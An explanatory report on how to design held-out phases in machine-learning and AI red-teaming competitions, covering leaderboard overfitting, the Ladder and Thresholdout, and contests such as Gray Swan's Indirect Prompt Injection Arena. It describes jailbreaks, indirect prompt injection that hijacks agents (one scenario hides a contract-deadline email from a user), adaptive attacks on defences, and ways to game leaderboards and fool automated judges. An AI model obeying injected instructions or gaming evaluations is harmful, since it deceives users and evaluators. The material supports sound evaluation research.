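# Designing held-out phases in AI safety competitions so that their results can be trusted

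## How two-phase contests work and what changes in a safety contest

In a machine learning competition, independent teams work on the same task until a deadline, and a fixed scoring rule ranks their submissions. One example, CASP, has compared methods for predicting the shapes of proteins every two years since 1994 (Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023, in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*). The commercial platform Kaggle hosts contests on almost anything a company or laboratory might want to predict. More recently, AI developers and government institutes have invited people to attack AI systems in such contests, and they treat the results as evidence about how safe those systems are.

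Prediction contests usually keep some of the test material hidden until the end, so that nobody can prepare for it directly. Some organisers of safety contests have copied this practice. It is not obvious that they should, because the results of prediction contests and attack contests tend to err in opposite directions.

### A prediction contest from start to finish

*Volvo Discovery Challenge at ECML-PKDD 2024* (Rahat, Mashhadi and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest small enough to follow from start to finish. Halmstad University in Sweden and the Volvo Group wanted a model to predict whether an undisclosed truck component was at low, medium or high risk of failing. Entrants received *training data* consisting of 157,437 readouts from 7,280 trucks, each labelled with the correct risk level. They also received *test data*, another 33,590 readouts without the risk levels, and submitted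 a file with a predicted level for each one.

During the *development phase*, which lasted a month, each entrant could submit five files a day. A program compared each file with the true answers for 20 per cent of the test data, and the entrant's best score appeared on a *public leaderboard*. In the two-week *final phase* that followed, each entrant could submit only three files in total. The program compared these with the answers for all the test data, and the resulting ranking decided the prizes. The eventual winner's score rose from about 0.53 out of 1 to 0.89 after 118 submissions.

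Hiding the answers stops entrants from copying them. It also guards against a less deliberate bias. Researchers who test their own method, using data and metrics they chose themselves, tend to find that it does well. Stolovitzky and colleagues call this the "self-assessment trap".

The *submission limit* deals with a different problem. Each score reveals a little about the hidden answers, and with enough scores an entrant can learn them by trial and error. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, explain how this affects the leaderboard. The organiser wants to know a model's true error, which is its average error over all the cases that the world might produce, but the leaderboard can show only the average error over the *n* cases in the test data. The leaderboard figure is an unbiased estimate of the true error as long as the entrant chose the model without any knowledge of the answers to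 those *n* cases, but not once the entrant starts using earlier scores to choose each new model.

Take an invented test of 100 yes-or-no questions. A team that knows nothing about the subject submits 200 sheets of coin tosses. The average sheet gets 50 right, but the best of the 200 will get about 64, and 64 is what the leaderboard shows. On 100 new questions the team is back at 50. The inflation is *leaderboard overfitting*. Real entrants do know something, and the inflation is often far smaller: in the Volvo contest scores fell by only about 2 per cent between the phases, and the top three kept their places. (Entrants had already had feedback on a fifth of the final answers, so a wholly fresh test might have cost them slightly more.)

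Many platforms have no separate final phase. They split the test data in two and, as Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* explains, compute two scores for every entry but display only one. The hidden scores form a *private leaderboard*, which decides the ranking and is revealed after the deadline. This exposes overfitting well enough. But the split is usually random (Massaron and Banachewicz, 2022, *The Kaggle Book*), so the private data resemble the public data, and a good private score does not show that the model would cope with new kinds of data.

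An organiser who wants that assurance has to change the material. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a contest to predict how well neural networks generalise. Entrants saw scores on one pair of tasks during the open phase, and four other tasks alone decided the winners. Volvo's organisers made a milder change. All the training data came from the first generation of the component, while half of the final score depended on the second. A *distribution shift* is a difference in kind between the material that entrants prepare on and the material that decides their score.

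The final phase needs its own cap on submissions, or teams would begin their trial and error again on the final answers. A cap also fails if one person can register as several teams, so Stolovitzky and colleagues want the rules to forbid this.

### Answers or software

Volvo's entrants submitted predictions, so they had the test readouts on their own computers for six weeks. The second-placed team had its model predict the risk levels for the test data, then added some of those predictions to its training data. The winner noticed that the second-generation readouts had a different spread from the rest and rescaled them separately. Both moves were legitimate, but they mean that the final scores describe models whose makers had already studied the test data, though not the correct answers.

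Alternatively, entrants submit software, and the organiser runs it on data that never leave the organiser's machines. This is called *sequestered testing*. In Kaggle's version, the "code competition", entrants see a few sample cases and submit a program, and the platform swaps in the real test data when the program runs. Kaggle can also cut the program off from the network while it runs so that nothing gets out, according to *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025). In this paper Kaggle is assessing its own product, but the paper does describe how often things go wrong. The main problem it describes is *leakage*, any route by which entrants or models get information about the test that they should not have. In a contest on detecting signals from extraterrestrials, the organisers had processed the files in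 order of their labels and left the timestamps on, so entrants could work out the labels from them.

Sequestered testing would not have prevented that leak if the hidden files had kept their timestamps. The surest remedy is to test on data that did not exist when entrants submitted their work. The organiser of the Konwinski Prize, a software-repair contest, froze the entries for three months and then tested them on problems that programmers had reported during that time.

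### The entrant as object and the entrant as instrument

All these procedures assume that the entry is what the organiser wants to measure, which seems so natural that contest guides rarely mention it. When a team enters a truck model, for example, the score describes that model. Too much feedback pushes the score up, so organisers limit feedback.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines *red teaming* as structured testing, often by adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. In a red-teaming contest, the organiser puts up a model, or a safeguard around a model, and the entrants try to break it. Here the organiser wants to measure the model and uses the entrants as the measuring instrument, so weak entrants can miss flaws and make the model seem safer than it is.

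Suppose a reasonably skilled attacker succeeds against a chatbot once in every 200 attempts. An organiser used to prediction contests allows ten attempts in the final phase. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.005 and *k* = 10, the chance is about 5 per cent, so nineteen times out of twenty the chatbot finishes the contest with no recorded failures. With 1,000 attempts on the same chatbot, the chance is above 99 per cent. The formula probably makes the capped contest look better than it is, since real attackers learn from their failures and *p* rises as they go.

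There is good evidence that the number of tries matters this much. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports a contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. On a subset of the attacks, a single query made the models break their rules on 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours tested, and ten queries raised this to nearly 100 per cent for most models. An organiser who stopped at one query would have reported some of these models as safe on four out of five behaviours. NIST also says that current evaluations may miss weaknesses open to attackers "with more time, resourcing, or luck".

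Limits still have a place in a red-teaming contest because organisers also rank the attackers, if only to award prizes. An attacker who has spent weeks on one model may have found a quirk of that model or of the scoring program, and have no skill that carries over to other models. Overfitting is then as much a concern as in an ordinary contest. A single contest can therefore need tighter limits for ranking attackers than for ranking models.

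### What counts as an attack, and as a success

NIST uses *jailbreak* for an attack in which the system's own user tries to get round the restrictions on the model's output, for instance to obtain help that the model should refuse. A *prompt injection* exploits the fact that a language model receives instructions and data through one channel. The attacker supplies text that the model treats as an instruction, against the wishes of whoever set the system up. In a direct prompt injection the user types this text, while in an indirect one a third party plants it in an email, web page or file that the model will read later, and the user is often the victim. Indirect injection matters most for *agents*, which are models that can take actions such as sending messages or running code. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US Center for AI Standards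 and Innovation (CAISI), also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking".

The contest that CAISI discusses is the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, run by the company Gray Swan. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the 41 scenarios they wrote for it. Each scenario specifies a harmless task for the agent, a part of the outside data that the attacker controls, and a *target behaviour*, the specific forbidden act that the attacker must make the agent perform. In one scenario, the attacker must get an agent that is sorting a user's email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses it. An *attempt* is one try against one model and one target behaviour, whether or not the attacker sends it for judging.

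A *judge* then decides whether the attack worked. It may be a person, a program or another model. Most scenarios in the Arena had two judges. A program checked whether the agent had performed the act, and a language model scored the agent's closing message out of ten on criteria such as whether it concealed what had happened. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) separates the judge from the true standard of success, which organisers can rarely apply directly. The judge stands in for that standard and makes mistakes.

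The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the number of successes divided by the number of tries, but tries can be counted in different ways. Participants in the Arena made 271,588 attempts, sent 67,634 for judging and succeeded 8,648 times. Dziemian and colleagues divide by attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 per cent. Dividing by judged submissions would have given 12.8 per cent. Another option is to count the target behaviours on which anyone succeeded at least once. Only 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust of the 13 models, succeeded, yet attackers succeeded at least once on 13 of the 37 behaviours in the main contest. Both figures are correct, but a rate means very little without its denominator, and Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often leave the definition unclear.

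### Kinds of safety contest

In the most familiar kind of contest, which includes the Arena, human attackers face fixed models. In a second kind, the attacker is a program. *AI Agent Security Part 1 The Replay Benchmark and Trajectory Search EDA*, a participant's write-up of a 2026 Kaggle contest, explains that entrants submit code that searches for attacks. The Korean version of the write-up lists OpenAI, Google and IEEE as hosts and a main prize pool of $240,000. The red-teaming track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) also aimed at automated methods, with one model to attack in the development phase and another in the final.

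Other contests ask entrants to build detectors for hidden faults, such as a *trojan*, a malicious change to a model that stays inactive until an attacker's signal triggers it. The organizers measure the entry itself, much as in the Volvo contest, and the usual safeguards against overfitting apply with little change.

In contests where entrants submit both attacks and defences, each side is tested by the other. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes one with 22 attacking and 21 defending programs. Its development phase produced an archive of 93,291 battles, and two held-out rounds of about 9,200 battles each followed in April 2026. Its analysts also checked whether the defenders still gave helpful answers to harmless requests, since a defence that refuses everything is hard to break but useless. Organisers can also supply the defences themselves, as in the contest in *The Attacker Moves Second*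 (2025), which set human attackers against ten models and five defences. Other contests are about oversight, and their entrants work on the checks around a model that its operators do not trust.

### What labs and regulators want to know

A lab wants the attacks themselves, so that it can repair what they exploit. If the contest recurs, it can also see whether the repairs hold. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of the Arena between late 2025 and August 2026, and gives improving future models and safeguards as a reason for co-sponsoring another contest. A government evaluator has somewhat wider interests. CAISI wants to learn how well defences will withstand real adversaries, who keep adapting, and how much models differ, so that people choosing between them can weigh the risk. It also uses the attack data to improve its own tests.

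A lab about to release a model, or a regulator about to accept a safeguard, needs to estimate how much a determined outsider would find from what a contest's entrants found with the tries and feedback they had. A careful count can establish that attackers broke model A less often than model B in the contest. But as Chouldechova and colleagues point out, concluding that model A is safer requires an inference about attacks that nobody in the contest tried. Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their own rates as measures of security in real use, because participants spread their effort unevenly and the organisers showed them more of the agent's conversation than most real attackers would see.

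## Four views of what a contest result can prove

People who run and study these contests disagree about what the results can prove. Kaggle's staff trust a sealed test that every team takes at the same time. A group of security researchers trusts only tests in which attackers are free to adapt. Gray Swan and two government institutes think any result goes out of date, so they want to keep running new contests. A group at Microsoft doubts that most published attack rates can support the comparisons people draw from them.

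### Kaggle: seal the test and have everyone take it at once

Sculley and colleagues would allow no test question within a small distance of any training example, because people expect a generative model such as a chatbot to solve problems unlike those in its training data. For a spam filter, a test on data much like the training data is a reasonable guide to performance, because next week's email will look much like last week's.

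This standard is hard to meet with models trained on much of the internet. Every major language model that Kaggle's staff had tried knew the contents of Kaggle's standard test datasets in detail. Researchers call the presence of test material in a model's training data *contamination*, one form of leakage. A model that does well on a published exam may have learnt the subject or just seen the exam, and someone who cannot inspect the training data will struggle to tell which.

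Sculley and colleagues therefore rank leakage above overfitting as a danger. They were surprised by how well rankings on heavily reused benchmarks had held up on new data. As a rule of thumb, they propose treating a test as leaked once anyone has shared it online or sent it over a network to a model. The network condition matters because many leading models run only on their developers' servers, so an examiner has to send the developer the questions to test the model. Many developers let customers turn off logging of what they send, but the examiner must still trust the developer never to change that policy and every researcher who handles the questions never to make a mistake.

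Scientists normally publish a test so that others can check the result, but under this rule a published test is worthless. Sculley and colleagues compare this conflict to the uncertainty principle in physics, and would give up exact reproducibility if they had to choose. Others can still repeat the procedure, in which organisers write new tasks, run the contest, retire the tasks and start again. Each result then describes only one moment, so to learn anything more lasting, researchers would have to pool many contests in meta-analyses, as medical researchers do with trials.

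The procedure depends on many teams entering at the same time. If an examiner puts 500 new questions to model A in March and to model B in September, and B does better, B may be more able, or its developer may have trained it on questions that leaked in between. Testing both models on the same day rules out the second explanation, because the questions are equally new to both. A Kaggle contest can do this for thousands of entries. It also restores some of the reproducibility that the rule took away, because many independent teams work on the same problem at once and in effect reproduce one another's results before the deadline. If the organisers have missed a leak, one of the thousands of entrants will probably find it and tell the others.

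Organisers can also wait for the answers, much as the Konwinski Prize waited for new problems. In CAFA 5, a contest on predicting what proteins do, 1,625 teams made predictions about proteins whose functions no laboratory had yet determined. The organisers then scored the predictions against findings that biologists published over the following months. The AI Mathematical Olympiad needs answers that exist in advance, so mathematicians from several countries wrote new problems for it.

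Sculley and colleagues also answer the objection that benchmarking is already healthy because researchers release new benchmarks almost daily. They reply that publication spoils each of these benchmarks, and that a contest has the advantage of timing. Another objection is that a deadline shuts out good work that arrives late. They reply from experience that whenever Kaggle's staff have combined the submissions to a contest into a single solution, it has done little or no better than the top entries, and they conclude that a contest extracts nearly everything that can be learnt from its data. That seems fair for ideas that somebody had before the deadline, but combining submissions reveals little about ideas that nobody had yet. This gap would matter more in an attack contest, where one late success can overturn a clean result.

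Sculley and colleagues think contest scores can mean something outside the contest, because hosts have strong reasons to choose a realistic measure. They give the example of a contest to predict how quickly mRNA vaccines degrade. In four weeks entrants improved on the best existing predictions by 25 per cent, and the hosts then confirmed that the solutions also worked on much longer RNA sequences than those in the contest.

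Some people think that LMArena, a site where the public writes questions and votes on models' answers, already solves the leakage problem. Sculley and colleagues like its constant supply of new questions, but they doubt that an anonymous crowd can match test cases designed by experts. The most radical objection is that independent evaluation is obsolete and each company should see how a model performs in its own work. Sculley and colleagues accept this for highly specialised uses. But if everyone did it, researchers would lose their shared knowledge of why models do well or badly.

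All these examples concern what models can do, and none involves an attack. Applied to a red-teaming contest, the argument supports keeping the target behaviours secret until the final phase, so that developers can't train models to refuse exactly those acts and attackers can't prepare attacks in advance. But attackers have to send their attacks to the model, and if it runs on its developer's servers, each attack has leaked before anyone knows whether it worked. An organiser who took Kaggle's rule literally could therefore never reuse a contest's attacks to test the next model.

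### Security researchers: let the attacker adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second*, whose authors include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, follows an older tradition from cryptography. Cryptographers call a system secure only if no attacker with a stated amount of computing power can break it, even with methods nobody has thought of yet. Since an essay by Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, they have also assumed that the attacker knows how the system works, because secrets tend to get out and a design that relies on secrecy is then no longer safe.

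Machine learning researchers found that small changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, and they published many defences at leading conferences. Other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, well-known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* argues that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Many now test a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks, or run an off-the-shelf attack program without adjusting it to the defence. The paper calls instead for *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker develops with knowledge of, or feedback from, the particular defence. The paper's adaptive attacks broke 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates close to zero in their original evaluations.

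The reasoning depends on attackers adapting to defences, which ordinary data doesn't do. A truck model that has overfitted to familiar readouts is still somewhat useful, because familiar readouts will keep coming. But an attacker who sees that a defence stops familiar attacks will try something else. The attacks that matter therefore differ from those the designer prepared for, and a good score on the old ones doesn't show that the defence will stop the new ones. Real attackers constantly create the kind of distribution shift that the organiser of a prediction contest has to create on purpose.

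The same researchers object to a tight *search budget*, which is the number of attempts, the time or the money that an attacker may spend before the result is counted. They want to know whether a defence works at all, and treat the effort needed to break it as a separate question. They would accept a defence that takes more computation to break than current technology can deliver, since much of cryptography relies on this, but not one that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours.

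A successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one, because it proves that the defence can be broken, whereas even a thousand failures don't rule out that a new attack will succeed. According to *The Attacker Moves Second*, the most a test can do for a defence is "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and this means something only if the testers tried as hard as they could. The paper therefore recommends that labs give human attackers the details of every defence in the system, and that academics spend time trying to break their own defences, then release the code so that others can try too. It also warns developers against treating any one automated attack as a target, since a defence that survives it may still fail against another.

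This is compatible with Kaggle's advice, although it seems to contradict it. Kaggle hides the test from the people who built the system, while the security researchers want attackers to know how the system works. An organiser could do both by hiding the target behaviours from the developers and explaining the defences to the attackers. The security researchers could not accept a final phase that presents an unfamiliar defence without explaining it and allows each attacker only a handful of attempts, because they would conclude very little if the defence survived.

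### Gray Swan and the government institutes: keep running new contests

The organisers of the largest public contests accept most of this diagnosis. Andy Zou, a co-founder of Gray Swan, objects that existing benchmarks fix their target behaviours in advance and use attacks that do not adapt. A model can do well on them and give its developer "a false sense of security" (Zou, 2025, *Current State of AI Agent Security*). Gray Swan therefore holds periodic contests in which anyone can attack the models, some of which are not yet public.

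A single contest would not be enough. Dziemian and colleagues note that leading models took less than a year to pass 90 per cent on several well-known ability tests. They expect security tests to go out of date even faster, because attackers and defenders both keep changing, and a fixed test soon consists of old attacks on models that hardly matter any more. They plan to repeat the Arena contest with new scenarios and the latest models, every quarter if possible.

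The two government institutes that worked with them, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, helped sponsor the contest and design its scenarios. CAISI had already run its own experiments on agent hijacking and concluded that evaluations need to be adaptive, even for systems that deal well with known attacks. It sees contests as a way to bridge the gap between a fixed benchmark and real adversaries, since human attackers in a contest also work on real models and defences. It claims only that contests offer "a better opportunity to measure" how defences will hold up.

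The systems under test have changed as well. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that when the company opened its Arena in September 2024, most applications were chatbots, and clever attackers could usually jailbreak even the best-defended models within about a day. Companies now deploy agents, which an attacker may reach through hidden text on a scam website. No chatbot contest from 2024 would have tested for this kind of attack. Gray Swan relaunched the contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and new scenarios every week until 2 November. Weekly releases work a little like a series of short held-out phases, since nobody can practise on a scenario before it appears.

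According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the company had run 19 contests on 147 models by December 2026. In a round that November, attackers succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most robust of 24 models and 11.4 per cent against the least robust. The company also uses attacks from the contests in its standing benchmarks, and keeps the items private so that they stay out of training data. This practice borrows from Kaggle, whose stricter rule counts an item as leaked once an examiner sends it to a model on a developer's servers.

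Repeating a contest introduces another problem because the attackers change too. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack frontier models, because the work has become more technical. The most successful attacker on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for it. If good attackers leave between contests, success rates will fall even if no model has improved. Gray Swan is trying to maintain the supply of attackers with beginners' challenges and training certificates. It has a commercial interest here because it also tests models privately for the labs, but the institutes reached similar conclusions without that interest.

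### Microsoft's critics: settle what the rate measures first

Chouldechova and colleagues argue by analogy with a medical trial. Suppose that 65 per cent of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40 per cent of those on the standard one. The figures are indisputable as a description of these patients. Expecting future patients to fare the same way is an inference, which depends on whether they resemble the patients in the trial and whether chance could explain the gap. Calling the new treatment "superior" goes further still, because survival may not be all that matters. The treatment could have bad side effects or cost more than most patients can pay.

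Suppose one jailbreaking method succeeds 65 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent. Researchers routinely conclude from such figures that the first method is better or, when comparing two models, that one is safer. They take the same two steps as the doctor, often without defending either. A medical journal would reject a trial that compared two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another. Chouldechova and colleagues find similar mismatches in well-known work on jailbreaks, such as comparing a success rate based on a single try with one based on the best of several hundred.

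They require that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and that each rate measure its quantity accurately. A bigger sample cannot secure either condition, because it reduces only random error. Uniform rules help but are not enough. Even if two models face identical attacks and the same judge, the comparison will mislead if the judge misreads one model's answers more often than the other's.

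Chouldechova and colleagues object to ranking models by counts from red teaming. They do not object to finding and reporting examples of bad behaviour, since an example can serve as an "existence proof" without any rate attached. A contest avoids some of the usual problems with such rankings, because its models face the same scenarios over the same few weeks, and in the Arena the attackers do not know which model is which. But the attackers still decide where to direct their effort, whereas patients in a medical trial do not choose their treatment.

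### Where the four groups agree

The first three groups all reject the fixed public test, but for different reasons. Kaggle's staff expect models to have seen it, security researchers expect attackers to get around it, and contest organisers expect it to be out of date. The Microsoft group's argument does not rule out a fixed set of prompts if the researchers choose them well and judge the answers accurately.

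Everyone who writes about attacks accepts that a genuine success proves something, but they also worry about how to tell whether a success is genuine. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked every attack by hand, because an automated judge is a model that an attacker can fool. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to publish the judge's error rates separately for each model under test.

Sculley and colleagues found overfitting less harmful than they had feared, while *The Attacker Moves Second* warns of a high risk of overfitting to small collections of known attacks. Both can be right, because the studies that reassured Kaggle's staff compared scores on old data with scores on new data of much the same kind, whereas an attacker looks for data of a different kind.

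### Where they part

That leaves seven questions on which the groups give different answers, or on which one group's answer makes trouble for another.

1. How much does repeated feedback inflate a score? Kaggle's experience suggests that it often does little harm in prediction contests. It is less clear that this holds for a defence whose designers tuned it against a fixed set of attacks.

2. Do scores survive new target behaviours and new models? Gray Swan and the institutes assume that they fade, which is why they keep running contests. Chouldechova and colleagues would first ask which wider set of attacks the score was meant to describe.

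3. Should attackers have a limited number of attempts? Kaggle's tradition relies on limits to keep scores honest. To the security researchers, an artificial limit mainly flatters the defence.

4. Who should move last when attackers and defenders both enter? The security researchers say the attacker, as the title of their paper announces. A common deadline of the kind Kaggle uses would give the last move to neither side.

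5. What do attack rates and clean results measure? The security researchers read a clean result as a report on how hard people tried. Contest organisers also publish rates model by model and treat large differences as informative, and the Microsoft group wants to see that step defended.

6. Who should hold the hidden material, and who can check the result? Kaggle offers itself as the trusted keeper and accepts that nobody can rerun the same test. The security researchers want code in the open. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items to itself, but gave the full data from the Arena contest to the two government institutes.

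7. What may a lab or a regulator do with a contest result? Using the attacks to repair a model is uncontroversial. CAISI also hopes that contests will help people choose between models, which is the kind of comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues think the published numbers often cannot support.

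## How much repeated feedback inflates a score

The coin-tossing team in the earlier example raised its visible score by luck. It submitted 200 guesses, and the leaderboard showed the best one. A team that combines its guesses can get a much higher visible score. Calculating how much higher gives a sense of how bad leaderboard overfitting can get, though the records of real contests show that ordinary entrants don't come very close to that level.

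### A high score from coin tosses

Suppose an organiser generates 1,000 hidden yes-or-no answers by tossing a coin. No method can predict further answers of this kind, so every entry has a true accuracy of 50 per cent. Blum and Hardt describe an attack that still raises the visible score. The attacker keeps the random answer sheets that score above half and discards the rest. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015) describes a version that also uses the low-scoring sheets and is easier to follow.

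The team starts by submitting a sheet of random answers. It will get about 500 right but seldom exactly 500, and on average the score differs from 500 by about 13. If the sheet scores 513, the team keeps it. If it scores 487, the team changes every yes to no and every no to yes, which raises the score to 513. Either way, after one submission the team has a sheet that is right on about 51.3 per cent of the questions.

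One such sheet is nearly useless, but the team can make 100 of them and answer each question by majority vote. Each sheet has a 51.3 per cent chance of being right on each question, and the sheets err independently because the team tossed fresh coins for each. The right answer therefore gets 51.3 votes out of 100 on average, and chance typically moves this total up or down by about five, so the right answer wins on about 60 per cent of the questions. The leaderboard would show that 60 per cent, but the team would score about 50 per cent on 1,000 new questions. With five submissions, the same procedure would give a leaderboard score of about 52 per cent.

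With *n* hidden answers, a kept sheet has an edge over half of about 0.4/√*n*. Voting over *k* sheets multiplies the edge by about 0.8√*k*. Since 0.4 × 0.8 is roughly 1/π, the result is

visible score ≈ 1/2 + (1/π) × √(*k*/*n*)

as long as the score stays well short of 100 per cent. Blum and Hardt prove the square-root law in general form, without the constant. Four times as many submissions double the inflation, and so does a test set a quarter of the size. A team that merely picked the best of its 100 random sheets would show about 54 per cent instead of 60, and further submissions would help it far less.

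The table gives the visible score, in per cent, that a team with no knowledge at all should reach by this attack.

| Hidden answers | 5 submissions | 100 submissions | 1,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 57 | 79 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 52 | 60 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 51 | 53 | 60 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 51 | 53 |

Zheng ran the attack on 1,000 answers, and the visible score climbed to about 80 per cent within 1,000 submissions, as the formula predicts. Blum and Hardt ran theirs on 12,000 answers, and the leaderboard used 4,000 of them. The final sheet did far better than chance on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

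Rounding the scores gives only limited protection. The attack only requires knowing roughly whether each sheet scored above or below half, and Blum and Hardt's proof still holds when the reported scores are off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 answers. Kaggle reported scores much more precisely at the time, to five decimal places. Showing only the ranking isn't safe either, if the ranking is exact. Zheng describes how a person with two accounts could recover every answer by changing one answer at a time and watching which account moved ahead.

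Theoretical work cited in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) indicates that overfitting through reuse of test data is easier when questions have fewer possible answers. Many questions in safety contests have only two, such as whether a message is an attack or whether a model contains a trojan.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's algorithm, the *Ladder*, gives teams less feedback. It compares the score of each new submission with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by a set margin, the leaderboard shows it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise the leaderboard keeps the old score. With a margin of one point, a team at 70 per cent still sees 70 whether its next entry scores 70.6 or 45. The coin-tosser can therefore no longer tell most good sheets from bad ones, and has few known good sheets to combine in a vote.

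The proof is mostly counting. With a margin of one point, the displayed score can improve at most about 100 times, however many entries the team submits. That limits how many different histories of feedback the team could see and, since each entry can depend only on the feedback so far, how many different entries it could submit. Ordinary statistics can then guarantee that the test set is representative for all of those entries at once. The error in the displayed best score is at most on the order of (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises that bound by about a quarter, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard the square-root law allows ten times the inflation. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

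The Ladder's error bound shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so high accuracy requires a very large test set. Zheng estimates that a Ladder needs about 1,000 test cases to be accurate to within ten points and about a million to be accurate to within one point, which few organisers have. These guarantees hold against the cleverest possible entrant, so an organiser who expects less clever entrants can use a smaller margin.

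Blum and Hardt offer a version that sets the margin automatically. A new entry must beat the old one by about one standard error, a measure of how much the difference between the two would vary by chance. They tested it on 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, with 3,600 cases behind the public leaderboard and 8,400 behind the private one. The rankings hardly changed, with only a few swaps in the top ten, because there had been little overfitting to prevent. They also used the private data to compare the top entry on the public leaderboard with the nine behind it. After a correction for making nine comparisons, only two were significantly different from the leader. So even when a contest has little overfitting, its organiser may be unable to tell which of the leading entries is best.

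Zheng found that an entrant can exploit the self-adjusting version by changing only two answers at a time, which makes the standard error, and therefore the margin, tiny.

A more serious weakness appears when the test set is small, as is normal in medical contests, which often rely on a few hundred patients whose data nobody can collect again. In *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 patients with 1,000 measurements each, split them into three roughly equal groups for training, leaderboard and final scoring, and shuffled the outcomes so that no measurement predicted anything. Their simulated attacker submitted 1,000 models, each using one measurement, and noted which model caused the last jump in the Ladder's displayed score. The attacker then paired that model's measurement with each of the others, noted the last jump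 again, and kept adding measurements in this way. After ten rounds, the average squared error on the leaderboard had fallen to about 0.4, whereas guessing the average outcome would give about 1. On the final data, the expected error was still close to 1.

This attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, and Chaibub Neto and colleagues assume that the organiser sets no limit. The Ladder had protected the leaderboard against a simpler attack, but an attacker can still learn one useful fact from every jump in the displayed score, and with about 40 patients on the leaderboard, a few such facts help considerably. The researchers propose displaying the average score over several random resamples of the leaderboard data, so that attackers learn less from each jump. With too few resamples the score is useless as a guide, but with too many it is precise enough to exploit.

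Multiple accounts defeat the Ladder more easily, because it keeps a separate best score for each account. An entrant who opens a new account for every submission gets a fresh score each time, so the Ladder becomes an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng's bound therefore depends directly on the number of accounts but only logarithmically on the number of submissions.

### The reusable holdout

The same problem arises wherever researchers reuse hidden data, usually with no intention of cheating. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, give the example of an analyst who follows ordinary practice with 10,000 training records and 10,000 held-out records. Each record has 10,000 random attributes and a random yes-or-no label. The analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in the training data, keeps those that also do so in the held-out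 data, and lets the best 500 vote. The resulting model appears to be right more than 63 per cent of the time on both sets. Its true accuracy is 50 per cent, because checking each attribute against the held-out data, though meant as a precaution, fitted the model to them.

Their solution, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the held-out data. The analyst submits a model, and the program compares its accuracy on the training data with its accuracy on the held-out data. If the two are close (within about four points in the experiment), the program returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they are far apart, the program returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning results.

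The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a technique for releasing statistics about a group while making them depend very little on any one member. An analyst who can learn almost nothing about any single test case can't fit a model to the quirks of those cases. Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times the analyst overfits grows no faster than about the square of that size. In the experiment with random data, Thresholdout stopped the overfitting, although with looser settings than the proof requires.

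Thresholdout penalizes overfitting rather than the number of submissions. This seems better than a daily submission limit, which restricts careful teams as much as teams that guess at random. But Thresholdout needs a trustworthy training score for comparison, and in many contests teams submit only a list of answers or a program they trained elsewhere.

### What happened on Kaggle

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) examined how repeated feedback affected scores in practice, using 120 Kaggle classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. Kaggle's public and private leaderboards make this convenient to study, since any systematic drop from the public score to the private one is a sign of overfitting.

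Roelofs and colleagues looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy. Across all submissions, the public and private scores nearly always agreed. Some gaps appeared in the top tenth, where the most heavily tuned entries should be, but even in the four largest contests they were only about one percentage point. Gaps of the observed size were more common than chance would produce if nobody had overfitted, especially among the top entries. So there was some overfitting, but too little to matter much.

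Five of the 34 contests had clearly lower private scores. The organisers of one, on recognising surfaces from a robot's sensors, had not split the data at random. Another had a public test set of only 90 cases, and two had private test sets of 209 and 100. The fifth had about 4,000 test cases, but these were brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for a test set, but say a firm recommendation needs wider study.

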